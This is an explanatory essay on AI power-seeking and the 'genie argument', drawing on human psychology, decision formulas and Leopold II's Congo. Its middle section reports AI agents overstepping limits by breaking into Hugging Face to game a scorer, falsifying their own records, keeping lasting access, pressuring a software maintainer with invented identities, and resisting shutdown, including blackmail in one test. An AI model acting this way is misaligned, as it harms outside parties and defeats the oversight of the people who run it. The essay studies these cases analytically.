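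Lammers also compared people at different levels of organizations. According to Univers' *Power is not addictive*, managers below the top wanted power no more than people with no management position, and those at the very top wanted it even less. Lammers thinks this is because a high position lets people work at their own pace, and people with that freedom care less about power. This is the opposite of the Grimms' tale. But people at the top already have a lot of power, and they may not like to admit wanting more.

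The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes experiments by M. Ena Inesi and colleagues, who suspected that power and choice both satisfy a need for control. People who lacked power wanted more choice, and people who had plenty of choice strove less for power. If this also holds for someone with a genie, that person should lose much of any desire to rule, because nobody has ever had so many choices. This is a large extrapolation, though, since no experiment can offer anything close to a genie.

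Autonomy doesn't require anyone else to obey. Someone who wants only to be left alone would be happy in Turner's divided universe, where nobody in the other half could reach them. Ruling others may not even make someone more autonomous. Plato's tyrant commands everyone but can't travel abroad to see the sights.

If other people can take the genie away, its owner will have a harder time being left alone. The University of Groningen's *Self-governing often fails as managers are afraid of losing power* describes Sanne Feenstra and Janka Stoker's survey of 700 readers of a management magazine, which found that the less power managers had, the less willing they were to share it. This resembles Hobbes's reason for seeking power, which applies to a person who only wants independence as well as to one who enjoys giving orders.

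The two motives may have different consequences for other people. In *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues found that people who felt more power over others were more aggressive, in a study of 793 people, and more exploitative, in another of 445. People who felt more control over their own lives were less aggressive and less exploitative. These are associations, and aggressive people may just be better at getting power over others. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat every wish for power as a wish to dominate.

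### Why so few people try to rule

Five things might stop people from trying to rule. They may have no realistic chance, their wants may already be satisfied, they may care about others, they may fear punishment, or they may dislike the work. All five fit into the earlier formula for when an attempt to seize power pays, if we add a term $d$ for how much the work of ruling takes away from success:

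$$p(1-d)+(1-p)f-c>v$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $f$ is the value of failure, $c$ is how bad the agent considers harming others, and $v$ is the fallback value. Consider a comfortable person with $v=0.8$ who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and will go to prison if they fail, so $f=-1$. Their scruples and their dislike of the work each count for 0.3. The numbers are invented, and the table shows what happens when we remove some of the limits.

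| Limits removed | Value of trying | Fallback value | Does trying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.30 | 0.8 | No |
| Fear of punishment ($f=0$) | −0.30 | 0.8 | No |
| Poor chance ($p=1$) | 0.40 | 0.8 | No |
| Poor chance and dislike of the work | 0.70 | 0.8 | No |
| Poor chance and care for others | 0.70 | 0.8 | No |
| Poor chance, dislike of the work and care for others | 1.00 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Poor chance and satisfied wants ($v=0.2$) | 0.40 | 0.2 | Yes |

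The person does nothing in the first five rows, so an observer couldn't tell those rows apart. An agent that lacks one or two human limits may therefore behave as peacefully as a human, then try to seize power when one more limit disappears.

If people held back from seeking power only because they were unlikely to get it, any agent likely to succeed would try to rule. But poor odds don't always remove the desire for power. Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that cynical people still want power even though they seldom get it. This doesn't show what people without that desire would do if they had a real opportunity. Rulers who held great power are a better test, though they aren't a random sample of humanity.

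An agent should stop seeking more once it has enough, provided that some amount would be enough. Most people in the 33-country survey could name a sum. No amount would be enough for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and an agent that wants to cure every disease would need a very large amount. Material plenty would therefore keep an AI peaceful only if its wants had a limit. Even then, an expected utility maximizer might keep looking for tiny gains in certainty that most people would ignore.

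Thorstad's explanation is that people care about others. It predicts that an agent who didn't care would rob the bank as soon as robbery was safe and worth the trouble. How much people care is hard to measure because they often behave better when others are present. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reports that arousing people's desire for power could make them more generous, but that the effect depended on the presence of others. In an earlier money-sharing task, people with a strong power motive kept more for themselves. Some apparent care may be concern for reputation, and the owner of a perfect genie would no longer need a good reputation.

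In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that people act justly because they fear punishment, so just and unjust people would behave alike if a magic ring let them escape it. Experiments on dishonesty provide some evidence against this. *Cheating at the Top* found that dominance as a personality trait explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did. This suggests that character matters as well as opportunity, although being a manager in an experiment gives a person far less impunity than the ring would. Punishment may not deter an AI that expects to lose nothing by failing, but that wouldn't make the AI want to rule if it had no other reason to.

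People also differ in how much they like being in charge. In one experiment in *Cheating at the Top*, 72 of the 141 participants became managers and the rest became assistants. The managers felt considerably more powerful, with an average rating of 5.8 against the assistants' 4.3, and the more dominant managers liked the role more. A genie can do most of the work of being in charge for people who don't like it, and an AI may never have minded work. Some people would still dislike ruling even if it took no effort, because they object to power itself, and a genie can't remove that objection without changing what they want.

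A person with a perfect genie would be certain to succeed, couldn't be punished and would have no work to do. Other people's safety would then depend on whether the owner cared about them, disliked ruling, and could get everything he or she wanted without them. The same would be true of an AI, but we have less reason to assume any of these things about an AI.

### Ambition as a product of evolution

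Supporters of the genie argument can use human ambition as evidence only if they show that it comes from reasoning about means and ends. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks much of it doesn't. In an essay for the website Human Progress, which follows a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich, he argues that natural selection gave people desires for status, sex, safety, food and friendship because these tended to help their ancestors reproduce. A man who fights for a promotion may want rank because that desire helped his ancestors, not because he has worked out that rank will help him reach some further goal.

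Until recently, every goal-seeking agent people knew of had evolved in this way. Boudry thinks this makes us expect the same desires in machines. He points out that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate, although it can't win if someone unplugs it. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, does resist being switched off. Boudry thinks chess programs don't resist because their goal covers only one game, or even one move. He recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and remain subject to further instructions. Developers could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

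Boudry also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors. Boudry concedes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone meddle with their goals, which are two of the precautions in step 4 of the genie argument. He would attribute both to evolution too, but Pinker's example shows only that intelligence is possible without conquest, which leaves open whether it is possible without self-protection.

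The objection works best against the desire for rank, which people often seem to have for its own sake, and less well against routine precautions. People with very different aims open bank accounts, insure their houses and renew their passports, though evolution gave them no instinct for doing so. Evolution may have given them the wish to be safe, but they had to work out that insurance would help. This is modest evidence that agents who plan ahead arrive at similar means. It supports what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, but gives little reason to think such agents would disempower anyone.

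The chess program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its plans contain only moves on a board and can't take an off switch into account. It tells us little about a system that can factor being switched off into its plans and has a task that will take weeks. Boudry answers that developers can choose goals that don't give such a system a reason to resist shutdown. Perhaps they can, but then safety depends on whether they get the goals right, which is the point in dispute.

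Boudry accepts that AI systems would develop a drive to survive if they had to compete under blind selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks that the race between AI developers already amounts to this. Boudry and Friederich compare it instead to the breeding of domestic animals, because people decide which systems to keep and favour friendly, obedient ones. They warn that some systems might escape, copy themselves and go feral. If that happened, an AI could come to protect itself without reasoning that survival was useful, and it would be no less dangerous to those around it.

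### Restraint that an AI might not share

A similar doubt applies to human restraint. As Hobbes pointed out, even the strongest people have always had to live among others who could hurt them. They also needed other people's help, and evolution may well have favoured sympathy and a sense of fairness under those conditions. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank might then stem partly from humans' long dependence on one another. An AI that needed nobody and had no such history could understand his reasons without sharing them.

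Thorstad has a reply, though he directs it at Turner and colleagues' theorem about random rewards. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He denies that, with other parents and other genes, he could easily have had the two values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal either, even though most ways of shuffling the values would then favour a crime.

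He thinks the same of a superintelligence that can learn about morality, if its developers trained it in reasonably good, though imperfect, conditions. It would need to learn only enough to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. If he is right, an AI could learn the restraint that people partly inherit. Boudry's comparison with breeding gives a similar reason for hope.

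This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the number of possible bad goals. But it doesn't show that training can replace both upbringing and evolution, since Thorstad's parents were teaching a child who already had a human brain. Thorstad also mentions that bad goals are hard to detect, because a system that has them may have reason to hide them. A dog breeder selecting for friendliness has an easier task, since the puppies don't know what the breeder is looking for.

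If both doubts are sound, human behaviour is weak evidence about AI in either direction. It can still refute the claim that every agent with a genie would take absolute power, whatever its goals, because one agent that would refuse is enough. Many people probably would refuse, though none of them has had the chance to prove it. A survey of human beings cannot settle claims about most possible agents, or about the AI systems that people will actually build.

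### The few who do want power

For the safety of everyone else, the typical person may be the wrong one to study. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of people would seize power if they could, and that $n$ people, chosen at random, each get a genie. The chance that at least one of them would try is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If one person in a thousand would use a genie to seize power, the chance that at least one person does so is about 1 per cent with ten genies and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Even if the other 999 in every thousand are entirely decent, they would have to worry about the exception, and some of them might strike first for Hobbes's reasons.

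The people who hold power are usually those who wanted it and applied, but not all of them are dangerous. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* distinguishes people who want power in order to feel superior, in an authoritarian or materialistic way, from people who want it for other purposes, and proposes that only the first motive is linked to selfishness. Stavrova's finding about cynics is also partly reassuring. In ordinary life, people who want power usually need others to grant it, and those others can refuse, whereas a genie would grant it to anyone.

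Copies of one AI system would also differ from a crowd of people in how likely they are to include a dangerous member. The formula assumes that each person's character is a separate draw, so a large enough crowd almost certainly contains somebody dangerous. A thousand copies with the same goals count as only one draw. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developers have produced a system that would seize power, making a thousand copies leaves that chance roughly the same. But if they have produced such a system, there would be a thousand power-seekers with the same goals.

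## What AI agents did with access nobody gave them

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a narrow task and hadn't asked any of them to attack anybody. The agents had a chance to act together, and around 95 per cent of them were copies of a single experimental model.

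The genie argument predicts that a narrow task could lead an agent to take resources or access it was not given, protect itself against shutdown, and seek lasting control over people. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strong for taking extra resources or access, mixed for self-protection, and thin for seeking lasting control.

### Agents with tasks they couldn't finish

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into a program through a particular flaw. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It also switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later counted 198 out of 898 that no model had ever solved.

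Some agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

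According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the flag in the wrong way. The first explanation had been that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

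The agents broke into a company because they were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't checking the records in the way they feared, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Each agent could have several motives.

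| What the agent appeared to want | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| To help its peers | 21 |

OpenAI's own report describes the agents as cheats looking for solutions online. The table suggests that this description is true of most of them but incomplete. About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts. These figures are rough because AI agents did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.

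The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials come closest to what the genie argument predicts. Credentials are useful for many purposes, and these agents sought them before they had an exact plan for using them. This supports Goal Pursuit, Thorstad's name for the claim that agents tend to pursue the things that would help them. But it is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, which concerns agents with very different final goals, because these agents were nearly all copies of one model and were all trying to pass the same test.

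The incident also fits the earlier point about fallback value. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with a solvable task could pass by doing what OpenAI had asked, but an agent with an impossible task could expect almost nothing from doing so. Part of the difference may be because agents that solved their tasks stopped working and so had less time to find the message board.

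### Scruples that seldom stopped anyone

Many of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in, whereas most people do not rob banks even when they need money.

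A few agents showed some restraint. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. So the agents did have scruples, which in a few cases changed what they did. In the threshold formula, $c$ was above zero but usually too small to change their decisions. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none that did.

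Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that its systems had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond what they were allowed to do. In one case, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make the post's update time show a particular value. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took full administrative control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. The agent acted like Crawford's dictator of the universe, but on a single computer. Such behaviour became more common as training continued.

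This complicates the incident as evidence for the genie argument, much as evolution complicates the evidence from human ambition. An agent may look for extra access because it has worked out that access would help, or because training rewarded it for doing so. The agents' written reasoning includes a lot of explicit planning about how to reach their goals, so habit can't be the whole explanation. But an agent whose training never rewarded such behaviour might have planned just as well and used only the access it was given.

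### A person in the way

In step 3 of the genie argument, the obstacle is a person, such as an orchard owner who won't sell. Something close to this happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of the runs.

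In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Changes to the project needed human approval, so the agent researched its maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

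Impossible tasks only partly explain this behavior. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went beyond its task. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it hadn't thought models with safety training needed that instruction.

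Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. If the push towards extra means came from the challenge alone, it should have affected all seven models. But the models may have differed in ability as well as in scruples, since a weaker model may never come up with a tactic like inventing a colleague.

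AISI also couldn't establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may deceive a maintainer much as a player bluffs at poker, so the incident is weaker evidence about the agent's values. But if the maintainer had said yes, the effect on the people who used the software would have been the same whatever the agent believed.

### Staying switched on

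The case for expecting self-protection fits into one line of algebra. Suppose that somebody will press an agent's off switch with probability $g$ if the agent leaves the switch alone, and with a lower probability $f$ if the agent interferes. Let $U$ be the value to the agent of carrying on and $P$ the value of shutdown. Interfering then improves the agent's prospects by

$$\big[fP+(1-f)U\big]-\big[gP+(1-g)U\big]=(g-f)(U-P)$$

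This is above zero whenever the agent would rather carry on, even slightly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines it in detail. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the switch. If tampering bothers the agent by an amount $c$, it interferes only when $(g-f)(U-P)$ is greater than $c$.

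Thorstad thinks such arguments overlook the difference between what an agent wants by default and what it wants once someone has made a request. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. Similarly, an AI might prefer finishing its work to stopping, but still prefer to stop if someone asks. Its behavior would then depend on whether it recognizes the request and how much weight it gives it.

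Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

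A model doesn't need to value survival to behave like this. Suppose it values only solving the maths problems, with all of them worth 1 and half of them worth 0.5. If it has solved half and interfering is certain to prevent the shutdown, interfering gains it 0.5. The experimenters had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

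Schlatter's team therefore changed the instructions. When they told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that the models should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they said that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

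A team at Google DeepMind tested three leading models to try to remove the remaining ambiguity. In one version, they explained what a model had to do to comply. In another, they told the model they were shutting it down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. Resistance disappeared in both. The second result is especially hard to explain by a wish to survive, because a model with that wish should have resisted more once it knew it was about to be wiped. A model that cared about the problems could accept being replaced by one that would probably be better at solving them.

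Another experiment is harder to explain as a misunderstood instruction. Researchers gave Claude 4, an Anthropic model, fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It may still have been protecting its work rather than its existence, and it may have suspected that the emails were invented.

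Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that without intervention some future ones will too, but he denies that this gives much reason to expect resistance when a system's actions would lead to a catastrophe. Schlatter's models were doing maths and could harm nobody. It was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from a single model. These are good reasons for caution about the result, but counting how many models resisted may make the risk look too small, because the three that resisted most were also the most capable of the thirteen, and the agents of July 2026 belong to a later generation.

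Some evidence from those agents does not fit a simple survival drive. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to learn something useful to the others. Many of them thought they had already ruined their chances with the imagined scorer. One such agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Instrumental self-protection predicts these sacrifices. Omohundro's chess robot wouldn't resist being switched off if it had finished its own chess and being switched off helped it win. The sacrifices therefore count against the idea that these agents valued survival for its own sake. The instrumental argument doesn't explain why many agents helped others with no benefit to their own tasks. OpenAI's explanation is that it trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for doing so, and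 that the habit spread to situations where it hadn't given them one.

Some of the agents were reluctant. One tried to put off its experiment by two hours, and another pressed it to keep its promise. The first agent then wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently decided to go ahead. A different agent prepared a risky experiment but removed it minutes before handing in its work, because the chance of failing its own task was too high.

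### Control that outlasts the task

An agent that takes power briefly is much less dangerous than one that means to keep it. The July incident contains a few signs of agents trying to keep it. During an earlier round of the same test, in late June, agents created a lasting account for themselves on an internal OpenAI service and kept control of the service for about a week. Agents gained administrator access to the service again on 13 July, and the investigators couldn't tell what, if anything, the agents used it for. About 7 per cent of the agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators can't rule out others.

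In step 4 of the genie argument, an agent guards whatever it has won, but these agents showed less interest in guarding their access to Hugging Face. One agent, which had organized much of the earlier work on deceiving the scorer, hoped that the company's computers might be connected to the test. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. After Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, some noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited, or told the others. The agents falsified records to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

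Cotra nevertheless found the incident alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her own views, not METR's, she compared it with the cheating researchers knew about six months before, when single agents edited a test or opened a file of answers. Now more than a thousand agents had worked together for days on ambitious ways to deceive a scorer. To her this felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents might try to secretly run copies of themselves inside an AI company. They could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled AI development and eventually had the means to seize military power.

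One reader of Cotra's post preferred a simpler description, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communication and concealment helped. Both descriptions fit what the agents did, but they differ on how much further the same motives would take them. Cotra says the agents could easily have hidden their work from people if they had been thinking about people rather than the scorer. They plausibly had that ability, but each step of her scenario after the first requires agents that keep wanting control for months, and the July agents wanted to pass a test that would soon be over. Her percentage measures the growth in scale, cooperation and deceit, but not whether the agents' aims had become more lasting.

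The evidence about aims has serious limits too. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read millions of words of records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too favorable to the agents. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

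### The available plans and the agent that chooses

Some people who worry about AI would say that the danger lies in the task itself, and that the details of these agents' motives hardly matter. In 2023, Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, imagined picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, favouring shorter ones. We know only that the plan would achieve something extraordinarily difficult, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

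Alex Turner argued in January 2026 that this view confuses instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, with the claim that most plans that succeed at a hard task are dangerous. He argues that we can't predict what an AI will do from either claim unless we also assume something about how it turns its motivations into plans.

He explains this with what people in the field call the alignment tax, the chance of success that an agent gives up by sticking to safe plans:

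$$\text{tax}=p_{\text{any}}-p_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $p_{\text{any}}$ is the chance of success with the best plan of any kind, and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance with the best safe plan. If an agent could pass a test 97 times in 100 by cheating and 95 times in 100 honestly, the tax is 0.02. If the task is impossible by honest means and cheating works 60 per cent of the time, the tax is 0.6. The agent's circumstances determine the size of the tax, but the agent accepts it only if it is unwilling to use the unsafe plan. In the second example, an agent that won't cheat will fail.

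A reader objected that the number of dangerous plans might still be the best simple explanation of a disaster. If you close a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, about half the gas will end up on each side. A device that tracked every particle could in principle open and shut the door fast enough to trap most of the gas on the left, but nobody has one, so it is reasonable to explain the even split by saying that nearly all arrangements of the particles are even. Similarly, safe plans may exist but be so rare that no training method we have would reliably find them. Turner allows that a weaker claim may be true, that training an AI hard for success tends to produce one that chooses dangerous plans.

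The July incident partly supports both Bensinger's view and Turner's. The impossible tasks set a high tax, and agents with those tasks dominated the message board, as Bensinger's view would predict. But OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If the tasks were as impossible as before, the tax can't explain the fall, which fits Turner's view that how an agent chooses matters. The comparison is imperfect because the different software may also have changed what the model could do, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

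Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position close to Turner's in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", also from January 2026. He considers power-seeking a real risk but not inevitable. He thinks people who make the usual argument mistake a loose story about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, but Anthropic's researchers have found that their models are psychologically much more complicated.

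The July agents wanted to pass a test, help their peers, keep their promises and, occasionally, avoid doing wrong, so Amodei is right that a pie-lover with a single goal is a bad portrait of them. But their mix of motives did little to protect Hugging Face, and some of the less selfish ones, such as loyalty to the group, made the attack larger. Having several goals restrains an agent only if at least one of them gives it a strong reason not to do what it is about to do.

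Critics of Amodei's essay replied that present systems are too weak to test the argument. One argues that choosing actions by their consequences works so well in markets, war and every other kind of hard competition that an AI without some tendency to seek power won't be able to do what we most want from it. On this view, even if a company built a powerful AI that lacked this tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one that had it, so good behaviour from today's models shouldn't reassure us.

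A defender of Amodei answered that a programming agent could follow the argument that taking over the world would make its software slightly more likely to get written, find nothing wrong with the logic, and go back to writing code, because its training shaped it to do that. Getting to the Moon took deliberate reasoning from ends to means, but most human experts also do most of their work by trained habit. The critic thought this missed the point, because whether or not anyone can build an AI that works by habit, the ones that reason about consequences will win wherever competition is fierce.

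AI systems are now capable enough to test at least part of the argument. By July 2026 agents could break into a well-defended company, which is enough to show whether they will take extra means when these are within reach, and many took them. They may still be too weak to show whether an AI would take lasting control if it could. But anyone who dismisses good behaviour as a sign of weakness and counts bad behaviour as confirmation has made the argument impossible to refute.

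It would be better to agree in advance on what would count as evidence that an agent wants access in general. An experimenter could let an agent gain extra access during a task, tell it that the task is complete, and see whether it gives the access up. Keeping it would be some evidence of such a want, because an agent that wanted only to finish the task would have no further use for the access. The July attack nearly became an accidental version of this experiment, but early on 12 July something outside the agents' control seems to have stopped many of them at once, including the attack's main coordinators, before they could hand in their work.

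## Leopold II as limited king and as unlimited owner

The AI agents that took over one of OpenAI's internal services in June 2026 kept control of it for about a week. Human rulers have kept power for decades. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 until he died in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he was also the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa more than 70 times the size of Belgium. He answered to a parliament in Belgium but to almost nobody in the Congo, which makes his case unusually close to Glaucon's test with the ring.

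### One king, two countries

In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita treats Leopold's two reigns as a nearly perfect natural experiment. In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitution that left him considerable power, and he twice removed a cabinet because he disliked its policies. But he had to govern with ministers who depended on an elected parliament, and he complained openly about this constraint.

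Belgium industrialized quickly during Leopold's reign. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he backed a large programme of roads and railways to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law against employing children under twelve. He didn't make these laws alone, and the economy was already growing fast when he became king.

The Congo had no parliament or voters to restrain Leopold. In 1891 his government claimed all the land it considered vacant, including most of the forests where wild rubber grew. It leased large areas to private companies and made villagers collect quotas of rubber as a tax. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) describes how armed guards in the villages enforced the quotas. They flogged people and took hostages, and if a village repeatedly fell short, soldiers burned it and massacred its inhabitants.

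Leopold's army, the Force Publique, paid its men a low salary and a commission on what they delivered. Soldiers had to show severed hands as proof that they had killed rebels, and some mutilated people indiscriminately to raise the count. Leopold never visited the Congo, where his agents were already committing atrocities in 1886, the year he backed public works in Belgium.

### How many people died

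Nobody knows how many people lived in the Congo in 1885, so the size of the later fall in population is uncertain. Modern estimates range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed, but historians give that figure for the whole decline in population, which also reflects deaths from disease and hunger and a fall in births.

The figure of ten million comes from Adam Hochschild's book *King Leopold's Ghost*. According to the LitCharts study guide to the book, Belgian officials estimated in 1919 that the Congo's population had halved since the explorer Henry Morton Stanley began setting up posts for Leopold. If about ten million people were left, the population had fallen by about ten million.

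The estimated population loss depends heavily on the starting population. Stanley estimated 27 million, but Kivilu (1974) points out that he extrapolated this from 806,300 people, so each of them represented about 33. With ten million people left, a starting population of 27 million implies a loss of 17 million, while one of 12 million implies a loss of only 2 million. In *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson works backwards from the 1955 population to estimate that of 1885. This avoids Stanley's guess but requires assumptions about births and deaths in decades with few reliable records.

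The causes of the depopulation are uncertain too. Sleeping sickness may have killed 500,000 people in 1901 alone. The historian Jan Vansina estimated that violence killed less than 5 per cent of the population among two peoples in one region. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the depopulation between 1885 and 1940 mainly to infertility caused by disease rather than to extra deaths.

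None of this absolves Leopold's government, because men who spent most of the month looking for rubber couldn't clear new fields, and soldiers carried infections from one district to another. Historians still disagree about whether to call what happened genocide, as *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) notes. The estimates vary too widely to show how much worse the Congo fared than it would have under another colonial ruler, but even the lowest is catastrophic.

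### Who keeps a ruler in office

Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory, which he developed with several colleagues, to explain why Leopold ruled so differently as king and as owner. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the privileges the leader hands out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In this theory, leaders want first to stay in power and then to control as much money as they can.

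A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or land, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everybody. Suppose that a country has 1,000 adults, all in the selectorate, and that its ruler has a fixed budget of 1,000. A unit spent on private goods is worth 1 in total, which the coalition shares. A unit spent on public goods is worth 0.01 to each adult, or 10 in total. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bueno de Mesquita.)

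| Supporters the ruler needs | Value to each of 1,000 spent on private goods | Value to each of 1,000 spent on public goods | What the ruler must spend | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | Just over 10 | Almost 990 |
| 600 | 1.67 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

The last two columns depend on what a rival could offer. If the ruler needs ten supporters, a rival can promise 100 each to ten people. But a supporter who defects can't be sure of being one of the ten. If the rival picks them at random from the 1,000 adults, the chance is 1 per cent, so the promise is worth only 1. The ruler can therefore keep each supporter loyal by paying slightly more than 1. The rival could instead promise clean water, which would be worth 10 to everyone, but people have little reason to believe him because he too would need only ten supporters once in office.

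If the ruler needs 600 supporters, private goods are a poor way to win them, because each person's share is small. A rival does better by offering public goods worth 10 to each person. Supporters who desert the ruler would get that benefit even if the rival left them out of his coalition, so they lose nothing by deserting. To match the offer, the ruler has to spend the whole budget.

In the country with the small coalition, people go without public goods worth 10,000 so that the ruler can keep 990. This can happen even if the ruler doesn't hate them. He could spend the 990 on good works, and Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded autocrats. But he thinks such rulers are rare and that most of them have bad ideas about how to help. Mao Zedong, for example, seems to have wanted to improve the lives of the poor, but his Great Leap Forward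 caused enormous hardship.

On this account, Leopold governed Belgium well because he needed broad support there. He needed only the support of armed men in the Congo, so he governed it badly. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule of the Congo better reflects what he was really like, since he could choose the institutions there but had inherited Belgium's.

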